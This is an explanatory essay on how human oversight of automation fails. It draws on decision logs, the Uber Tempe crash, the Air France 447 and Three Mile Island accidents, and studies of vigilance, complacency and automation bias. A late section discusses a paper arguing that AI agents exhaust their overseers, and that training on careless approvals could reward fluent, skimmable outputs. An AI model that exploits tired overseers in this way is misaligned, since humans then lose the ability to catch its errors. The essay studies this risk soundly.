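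Recorded times show the order of events reliably only if the clocks agree. After the North American blackout of 2003, investigators had to reconstruct the sequence of events from thousands of data items, many with unreliable time stamps. The joint task force recommended that grid companies use time-synchronised recorders. At the furnace, a three-minute clock error could make it look as though the operator refused the proposal before it appeared.

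### Recorders in aircraft, plants and cars

Airliners carry the best-known event recorders. A flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. A separate recorder stores the voices and sounds in the cockpit. Together they cover inputs, responses and times well, and the crew's conversation often shows why they acted as they did.

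Flight recorders do not always capture what the pilots saw. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, the pilot flying was in the right-hand seat. The data recorder did not store the airspeed on his display or the positions of the guidance bars that may have prompted him to keep the nose up. The French investigators had to infer the positions of the bars. They recommended recording more of the displayed information and installing cameras to film the instrument panel.

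A recorder can also overwrite the evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so investigators lost the recording of the event. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring a move to 25-hour recorders.

A process plant usually stores its measurements in a data historian, a database of time-stamped readings that may go back many years. To save space, historians commonly store a new value only when a reading moves by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is one degree, the historian may not record a half-degree oscillation that worried the operator. The control system usually keeps a separate log of alarms and operators' commands. These two sources could supply the sensor inputs, response and times in the furnace entry, but they would seldom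 show which page was on the screen or why the operator refused. An owner who adds an optimiser also has to arrange for someone to record its version and settings.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data storage system that records when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date, the time to within about a second and, where relevant, a reason. The software version must also be identifiable. These records are mainly useful for establishing whether the car or the driver was in control. The system doesn't have to store what the car's sensors detected or where the driver was looking.

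### Record-keeping in EU law and a proposal for mines

The European Union's AI Act, which also requires human oversight, sets record-keeping duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Three provisions matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
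- **Article 19** requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control.
- **Article 26(6)** requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs under its control.

Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a furnace whose tubes wear out over years. If a manager lowered the weight the system gives to tube wear and a tube burst two years later, a company that had kept its logs for only six months could no longer show who made the change.

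The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who checked the results. No such list applies to grid companies, so a company could arguably comply with a log that omits what the operator saw on screen and the reasons for their decision. An optimiser designed only to increase output may not count as a safety component, even if its set points affect safety.

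*Canadian mines need an AI decision log before automation scales* (2026), an opinion article by Gleb Tsipursky in Canadian Mining Journal, suggests logging only decisions with significant consequences, such as which equipment to inspect first or where to explore. Each entry would identify the system and its recommendation, the data source or operating context, and the accountable reviewer. It would also state whether the reviewer accepted, modified or rejected the recommendation and why, and what happened afterwards.

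The last item is a useful addition to the furnace entry. If a technician finds the next morning that thermometer A reads six degrees low, somebody should add this to the record so that the company knows the operator was right to refuse.

Tsipursky argues for the log mainly because it helps the company learn. If experienced tradespeople keep overriding a maintenance alert for the same reason, the data or the model has a problem. If two shifts treat the same recommendation differently, the company has found a gap in training or governance. He proposes a 90-day pilot on one workflow, with a weekly review that also measures how long corrections take and whether the process creates extra work.

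The article doesn't report any results from such a log, and the five items it lists leave out the model version and what the operator's screen showed. Those omissions matter more when an operator has minutes to protect a furnace than when geologists spend weeks choosing where to drill. In an emergency, the operator shouldn't have to type a reason before cutting the fuel. They could add it once the furnace is safe, and the log could mark it as a later entry.

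### Tracking and tracing

Engineers may use "tracing" to mean following a decision back through the records. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the term a different meaning in their 2018 account of meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They asked when people have the kind of control over an autonomous system that moral responsibility requires, and proposed two necessary conditions.

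Under the **tracking** condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. This draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone who knows a fact would not have believed it if it had been false. Similarly, a system that tracks a reason would behave differently if that reason were absent. Suppose scaffolders are working beside the furnace. If the optimiser would propose the same throughput with or without them, it does not track their safety. But the condition applies to people and machines together, so the system as a whole could still track the scaffolders' safety if an operator would notice them and intervene. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator.

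Under the **tracing** condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities, its possible effects on the world, and the fact that people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a designer or manager can be responsible for a machine's action because of a decision they made long before the accident.

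A log can be complete without either condition being true. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the optimiser never compares the two thermometers, but assume that catching such errors is the operators' job. The operators know they will be held responsible for a burst tube, but believe the software compares the readings. Every field in the log may be correct, yet nobody both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. A company could close it by naming an engineer who must learn the optimiser's limits and sign for its use.

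Logs also provide limited evidence of tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. Engineers have to test this by changing the inputs, for instance to indicate that people are near the furnace.

The tracing condition is fairly weak because it requires only one suitable person, who need not be monitoring the furnace when it overheats. A system can meet both conditions and still have bad goals. Managers who knowingly wear out the tubes for profit could be in full control of the optimiser, and the account would then hold them responsible.

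### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over the automated system. Elish named this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Crootof and colleagues later adopted the term.

One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level they needed to know. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage in the pipes. Early headlines still attributed the accident mainly to human error.

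Her other main example is Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish argues that certification rules add to the imbalance. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so under these rules a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

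Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered when one had. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the software fault had already been identified, after months of inquiry, by the time the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

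Elish writes about public perceptions more than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, so her argument is about how much of the blame they deserved. To judge that, an investigator needs to know what the operators could see and change, and what other people had already decided.

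### The death in Tempe

Elish's article opens with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on unusually full evidence from the car's sensor logs and cameras, the tablet the operator used to communicate with the software, and the operator's phone records.

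The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The cameras showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads (nearly 11 minutes), including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

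Even this record was incomplete, because the camera that filmed her could not capture the phone. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

Several of the company's choices left it to the operator to prevent a collision. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's training prepared operators for them. The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but held back the brakes for one second to avoid reacting to false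 alarms, and did not warn the operator during that second. After that, it was designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying the pedestrian's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber fixed the interference after the crash.

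In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. It had video of its operators but rarely watched it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber could not document how often it checked the video, because it kept a record only when it found an infraction. According to The Information, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, warned senior executives by e-mail five days before Herzberg's death that the operators were not properly trained.

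The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ranking. Vasquez had driven the route in autonomous mode more than 70 times, and Green considers her loss of vigilance inevitable under those conditions. His argument is persuasive about wandering attention but less so about her choice to play a television show.

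Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, Polk (2019), the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain her reasoning. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", while her lawyer said Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

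The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had more control than the definition suggests, because she could have seen Herzberg in time and knew that watching the road was her job, so there was some basis for holding her responsible. But the evidence suggests that either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented the death, and only Vasquez, who was responsible for the inattention, received a criminal penalty. Elish's concept describes that outcome well, though it does not excuse her.

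The car's forward video made the operator look less culpable than she was, because what a camera captures can differ greatly from what a person could see. The video showed Herzberg emerging from darkness only about two seconds before impact, and soon after the crash Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. But when police drove the car along the same road at night four days after the crash, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. Polk also warned that the video probably did not show events accurately.

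A recorder that met only the minimum requirements of UN Regulation 157 would have recorded that the software was driving until Vasquez moved the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not where she was looking or how the software had classified Herzberg.

### Whether records shift blame and discourage overrides

Workers have good reason to be wary of decision logs. In Tempe, the cameras recorded Vasquez's glances in detail, while Uber could not show how often its managers had looked at the footage. If a record covers only the operator, investigators will find the operator's mistakes more easily than anyone else's. Chiodo and colleagues similarly warn against scapegoating the human for failures in a design that the human could not control.

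Logging can also discourage overrides if only refusals need a written reason. The operator who suspects thermometer A may decide not to bother.

These are better reasons to change what the company records and who can use it than to keep no record. Without the logs, investigators could not have disputed Vasquez's account, and she could not have disputed the company's account of its software. A fairer log would also show who set the optimiser's weights, who switched off a protection and who reduced the crew. The company could ask operators to explain refusals and a random sample of approvals, and let them choose a reason from a short list when they are busy.

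Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976, and NASA removes identifying details from reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives any fine or suspension if a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA's independence matters because pilots might not trust the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

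Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation in 2001. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, said that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase suggests that fear of punishment had kept many incidents hidden, although it doesn't prove that flying became safer. Control room operators may likewise report more overrides under similar protections, since most overrides are also events that nobody outside the shift would otherwise hear about.

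The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and American law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. These protections encourage companies and operators to cooperate with accident investigations. However, litigants can generally still seek a company's original logs, and the ban on using the reports in civil suits does not prevent a criminal prosecution.

A refinery could adopt a similar rule by promising not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith, even if it proves wrong. The promise would not cover an operator who falsified a reason or neglected the furnace. To make it credible, the company could have a safety engineer review the operators' reasons and pass only anonymous patterns to production managers. The company could not, however, guarantee that a prosecutor would never ask for the log.

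## How monitoring weakens as automation does more

A decision log can show that an operator approved a proposal after eight seconds, but not whether they were paying attention. Even operators with authority, time and good displays miss faults in the machines they watch, and many studies suggest that they miss more as the machines do more of the work. Most of these studies took place in laboratories, and specialists disagree about how far the results apply to trained crews in real control rooms.

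### Three ways to miss a fault

Suppose again that thermometer A, the only one the optimiser uses, has drifted low. An operator could catch the drift by comparing A with thermometer B. Falling vigilance, complacency and automation bias are three different reasons they might not.

Falling vigilance is a declining ability to notice rare signals during a long watch. An operator may look at two readings at four in the morning and not notice that they differ. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this decline in the 1940s because radar operators seemed to be missing submarines late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock face in steps and pressed a key when it made a double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Watching is also harder work than it looks. In a 40-minute simulated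 drive in a partly automated car, people detected fewer hazards as time passed and reported high workload and stress.

Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been working well. For example, an operator who is alert but busy with another unit hasn't opened the page showing thermometer B for weeks. This can be partly reasonable, since someone with forty things to check should spend less time on the reliable ones. It becomes dangerous when people check less than the real failure rate warrants, and operators can hardly know that rate for a system they have never seen fail.

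Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice, or its lack of an alarm, over other available evidence. The operator sees that B is six degrees above A but still approves the proposal to raise the temperature. Researchers call this an error of commission. Failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003, is an error of omission.

A rest break could restore the first operator's vigilance, but it would do little for the second, who is not tired, or for the third, who has already seen the evidence.

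### Complacency when there is other work to do

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants used a simplified flight simulation in which they steered towards a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system managed the engines. The automation sometimes failed to correct an engine fault, and the participant then had to notice and intervene. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

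After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation detected about 33 per cent of its failures, while those with variable automation detected about 82 per cent. Seeing the automation perform badly at times apparently gave people a reason to keep checking it.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other work drew their attention away. If an owner tests a control room by seating operators in front of the optimiser with nothing else to do, the operators will probably catch most of its mistakes, and the owner will learn little about how they would perform on an ordinary shift with three other units to run.

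The experiment may also overstate how well operators detect failures in real plants. Its participants faced many failures in a short time, while an optimiser may run for months without a serious one. People are often poor at detecting a system's first failure and improve once they have seen it fail, so an average over many failures can hide poor detection of the first.

### Checking the evidence and still getting it wrong

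It would be natural to assume that operators who follow bad advice have not checked it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that many of them had. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, which could develop nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. One group diagnosed and managed the faults by hand. The other three had different aids:

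- one that diagnosed the fault
- one that also recommended what to do
- one that also carried out the recommendation if the participant agreed

The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group working by hand, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly.

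The computer logged every reading that participants opened. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, and seven had skipped some. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people discount contradictory evidence and others look at it without taking it in.

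This weakens a common defence of approval steps. An entry in the furnace log that the operator opened the page with thermometer B proves only that the reading was on the screen. Requiring the operator to enter the difference between the two thermometers' readings before approving would be a better test of attention.

The aids also raised the share of ordinary faults that participants diagnosed correctly, from 91 per cent by hand to about 100 per cent, and the most automated aid was the fastest. The share of people who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids, so on this measure having any aid mattered more than how much it automated.

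### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The best-known evidence that monitoring suffers as automation increases is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

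Onnasch and colleagues first ranked the conditions within each experiment, starting with manual work at 0. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more of the work within one stage, such as choosing an action instead of listing options, or if it took over a later stage. The ranks show only order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3.

They then ranked the results. If two conditions differed significantly in performance, the better one had the higher rank, and if they did not, the two were tied. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if more automation always goes with a better result, −1 if it always goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. With no ties, it is

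tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The life-support experiment, one of the 18, shows how this works with ties. After the aids were taken away, participants had to manage faults by hand again. Those who had used the two less automated aids had improved since the start, while those whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse. Call the aids 1, 2 and 3. Aids 1 and 2 tie, and aid 3 is worse than each of them, so two pairs are in the opposite order and none is in the same order. The version of tau that allows for ties divides by the square root of the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other:

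tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82.

Averaged across the experiments, the main results were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.242 |

If there were no ties, a tau of +0.509 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about 75 of every 100 comparisons, and a tau of −0.337 would mean that it did worse in about 67. The situation awareness result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the workload result narrowly missed it.

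Tau does not measure how much worse people became. The life-support experiment has a tau of −0.82, even though the drop was small and Manzey and colleagues called the evidence for it weak. A much larger drop with the same ranking would give the same tau. An owner therefore can't use −0.337 to predict how many more faults operators will miss.

### Whether the danger begins when the machine chooses

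Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that the harm increases sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. At the furnace, this boundary separates software that detects tube fouling from software that recommends setting the temperature to 364 °C. In the six experiments that crossed the boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, both much further from zero than the averages across all the studies.

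Their explanation is plausible. To choose a set point, an operator has to consider the crude, the tubes and the readings, and so builds a picture of the furnace that is useful if the optimiser stops working. An operator who only approves set points can skip most of that thinking.

However, the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how people managed after the automation broke down. Both came from the same Berlin group, and their values of −0.82 and −1 average about −0.9. In the experiment that produced the −0.82, people got worse only when their aid had carried out actions as well as chosen them. That result puts the boundary one stage later, between choosing and acting.

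The meta-analysis therefore points to a gradual trade-off more than to a sharp boundary. It also rejects the popular idea that a medium degree of automation is a safe optimum, because each increase seemed to add some risk. Where recovery from failure is a serious concern, it recommends that people keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that these findings apply there. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they trace their doubts to simulator studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In a companion article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students.

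Even those four give little support to the trade-off. Two used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task. In the third, which used air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on any outcome. In the fourth, more automation helped airline pilots in routine conditions. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after the automation stopped working.

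The pilots' experiment, though, suggests that professionals are vulnerable to wrong advice. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and they did worst with the version that also recommended a response. The meta-analysis's measure of performance after a failure doesn't cover this result, because it included only cases where people had to resume the task by hand.

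*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The study found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

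The authors of the meta-analysis objected in the same journal. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five criticisms:

- The "failure" was a valve that did not close. The computer support itself kept working, so it could have helped the crews deal with the valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
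- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its costs.

The first criticism is the most serious. At the furnace, the experiment corresponds to a pump failing while the optimiser works correctly. It provides some reassurance that good computer support doesn't make trained crews worse at handling that kind of fault, but little evidence of how they would handle an optimiser that misreads a thermometer and recommends more heat.

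Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finding no effect is still informative, because they suspect that the effect outside the laboratory is trivially small. They also questioned their critics' idea of failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and uses aviation accidents to show what narrow definitions leave out. The point applies to the 737 MAX, where MCAS followed its programming but received a false sensor reading. An experiment in which an aid simply switches off is weak evidence of how pilots would cope with that.

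Some engineers find it unhelpful to rank automation by level. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful for designing drilling systems. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, nobody said yes. A plant combines controllers, safety systems and software in ways that don't fit on one scale.

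Neither side has shown what happens when expert crews work for months with a highly reliable system that then gives them bad advice. The student experiments show that the danger is real for people with a few hours' training, but the nuclear study shows that an owner shouldn't assume the same losses in an expert crew. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

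Even if monitoring does weaken, the owner may still be right to automate. Suppose an optimiser makes 1 bad proposal in 1,000 and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those. One proposal in 10,000 is then both bad and approved. A better optimiser makes only 1 bad proposal in 10,000, but the operator checks less and misses half of them:

1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000.

If an optimiser makes 1 bad proposal in 1,000 and the operator catches nine in ten of these, 1 proposal in 10,000 is bad and gets through. If a new optimiser makes only 1 bad proposal in 10,000, but the operator monitors it less closely and catches half, then half as many bad proposals get through as before. But if the new optimiser made 1 bad proposal in 2,000, then 1 in 4,000 would get through, two and a half times as many as before. The owner needs to estimate both how often the new optimiser makes bad proposals and how many the operator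 catches, and can't assume the operator will still catch nine in ten after the software changes.

### Attention in partly automated cars

Much of the newer evidence comes from cars, because millions of people now supervise automation while driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All the studies compared manual driving with using systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road.

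Mental workload did not differ significantly between driving with and without the automation. But with the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone. This pattern resembles complacency more than fatigue, because drivers used the attention the automation freed for something else.

Individual studies don't all agree. In two of the road studies, drivers who were used to such systems still gave more attention to other tasks when the automation was on, which suggests that experience doesn't prevent the problem. In another, with 71 drivers, reaction times were similar overall but lengthened faster during automated driving, as would be expected if vigilance were falling. One project found more glances away from the road in one of its two groups of drivers and no difference in the other.

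Looking away is a weaker measure of danger than failing to respond. Unlike plant operators, drivers usually have no special training, work alone, and have no shift supervisor. Still, the studies cover the use of real equipment over periods of up to a year, which laboratory experiments on monitoring rarely do.

### When a person makes the combination worse

Adding a person to a capable system can lower its accuracy even if nobody is tired or distracted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone, but in many cases AI alone would have done better still.

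People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at a task can tell more reliably when the AI is wrong. People who are worse at it sometimes overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

Most of these experiments measured average accuracy on tasks such as classifying images or making forecasts. A refinery operator who unnecessarily lowers the furnace temperature ten times a year could reduce average efficiency and still be worth having if, once in ten years, they prevent a disaster by stopping a tube from bursting. The meta-analysis does not directly estimate that benefit, but it is evidence against the assumption that a human check can only help.

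Recent evidence from control rooms is more limited. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how automating procedures affects workload and trust. But an operator can report a comfortable workload, have well-founded trust in the automation, and still miss the one occasion when the procedure is wrong.

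### The argument that AI agents push people out of the loop

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction, have revived these concerns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current ways of building and using agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them, and that the work of overseeing contributes to this damage.

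They argue that an agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than a person can review them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. They then lose track of what the agent is doing and, with less practice, lose some of the skill needed to judge it, which leaves them badly prepared to catch a serious error.

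The paper adds a step that older automation research did not have to consider. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careless approval easier and the next round of feedback worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a potential danger and have not measured it.

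The general claim that automation leaves people less ready to intervene rests largely on work in aviation and process control, including Bainbridge's. The evidence about approval fatigue and skipped checks comes mainly from programmers using coding agents and people using chatbots. For example, experienced developers sometimes trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites a study of essay writing, a task very different from operating a furnace, that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models.

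Some of this should carry over to plants. The refinery optimiser that sends a new proposal every minute causes the same kind of approval fatigue as a coding agent that keeps asking for permission. The fatigue is more serious in a refinery because a burst tube can't be undone, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The training loop applies only if the vendor uses operators' approvals to improve the optimiser. An owner can ask whether it does, and insist that the vendor judge proposals by what later happened to the furnace.

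In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic for industry. A programmer is both the agent's user and its overseer, and often wants it to finish so that they can move on. An operator can have oversight as a main duty, and can have training, colleagues and a separate safety system to help. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It answers that agents take actions while search engines only return results, and that capabilities are changing too quickly for people to adjust. That reply seems fair for software that changes every few months, but less so for a plant that keeps the same version for years.

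### Remedies that change what the operator sees

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, but give few measurements of how well they work. The evidence elsewhere is uneven.

Varying the automation's reliability had the largest effect in the 1993 experiment, raising detection from about 33 to 82 per cent. No owner would deliberately make an optimiser less reliable, but varying how much the software does is a safer way to get some of the benefit. For an hour each shift, the optimiser could display its analysis of the furnace while the operator chooses the set point.

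This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes with the situation or at the operator's request. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared it with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation improved measures of safety and failure handling by about 0.30 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.55, and reduced reported workload by about 0.50 standard deviations. The safety measures were mostly laboratory substitutes, such as situation awareness scores. Because the comparison group included manual work, the figures don't show exactly how much an owner would gain by replacing fixed automation with adaptive automation.

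In Johnson's review, switching control worked best when it was triggered by signs of the operator's state, such as high workload. It worked least well when triggered by poor performance, and some people found this stressful because the machine seemed to take over whenever they faltered. A fixed hour of manual choice avoids that problem, as long as the operator can postpone it during an emergency.

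Engineers can make failures less rare by inserting test faults, which are proposals they know are wrong. The software occasionally displays one and records whether the operator refuses it. Research on visual search gives one reason to expect this to help operators catch real faults. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. The experiment varied how common real targets were, so it doesn't show how much a few test faults would help in a control room.

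Test faults also measure attention, though slowly. If an operator catches 14 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. At one test per shift, even that rough estimate would take 20 shifts. The system must also automatically cancel any test proposal the operator approves, so that a failed test never heats the furnace. Operators have to treat every odd proposal as real, which is harder if they come to expect tests.

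Letting people see the automation fail during training is a cheaper alternative. In earlier experiments by the Berlin group, people who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. A refinery could do this on a simulator without risking production. The effect may fade over months of good advice, so the training would probably need to be repeated.

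### Remedies that change how the operator works

Asking people to form a judgement before they see the machine's advice is meant to keep the advice from shaping how they read the evidence. At the furnace, the operator might enter a preferred set point before seeing the optimiser's. A difference of more than two degrees would require a second look.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach and similar ones with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An operator with dozens of proposals to review would have more reason to dislike the extra step, and might learn to enter whatever the optimiser usually recommends. The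 extra step therefore suits a few important decisions, such as raising the temperature above its normal range, better than every small adjustment. It is unsuitable when the operator has only seconds to act.

Rotation addresses falling vigilance most directly. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. European airport security rules apply the same idea, normally limiting screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Screeners need to remember little about the previous bag, but a furnace operator needs to know that the crude changed an hour ago and that thermometer A has been behaving oddly. Some of this information could be lost at each handover. Switching between active and passive tasks during a shift, while staying responsible for the same units, would give the operator a rest from watching without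 a full handover.

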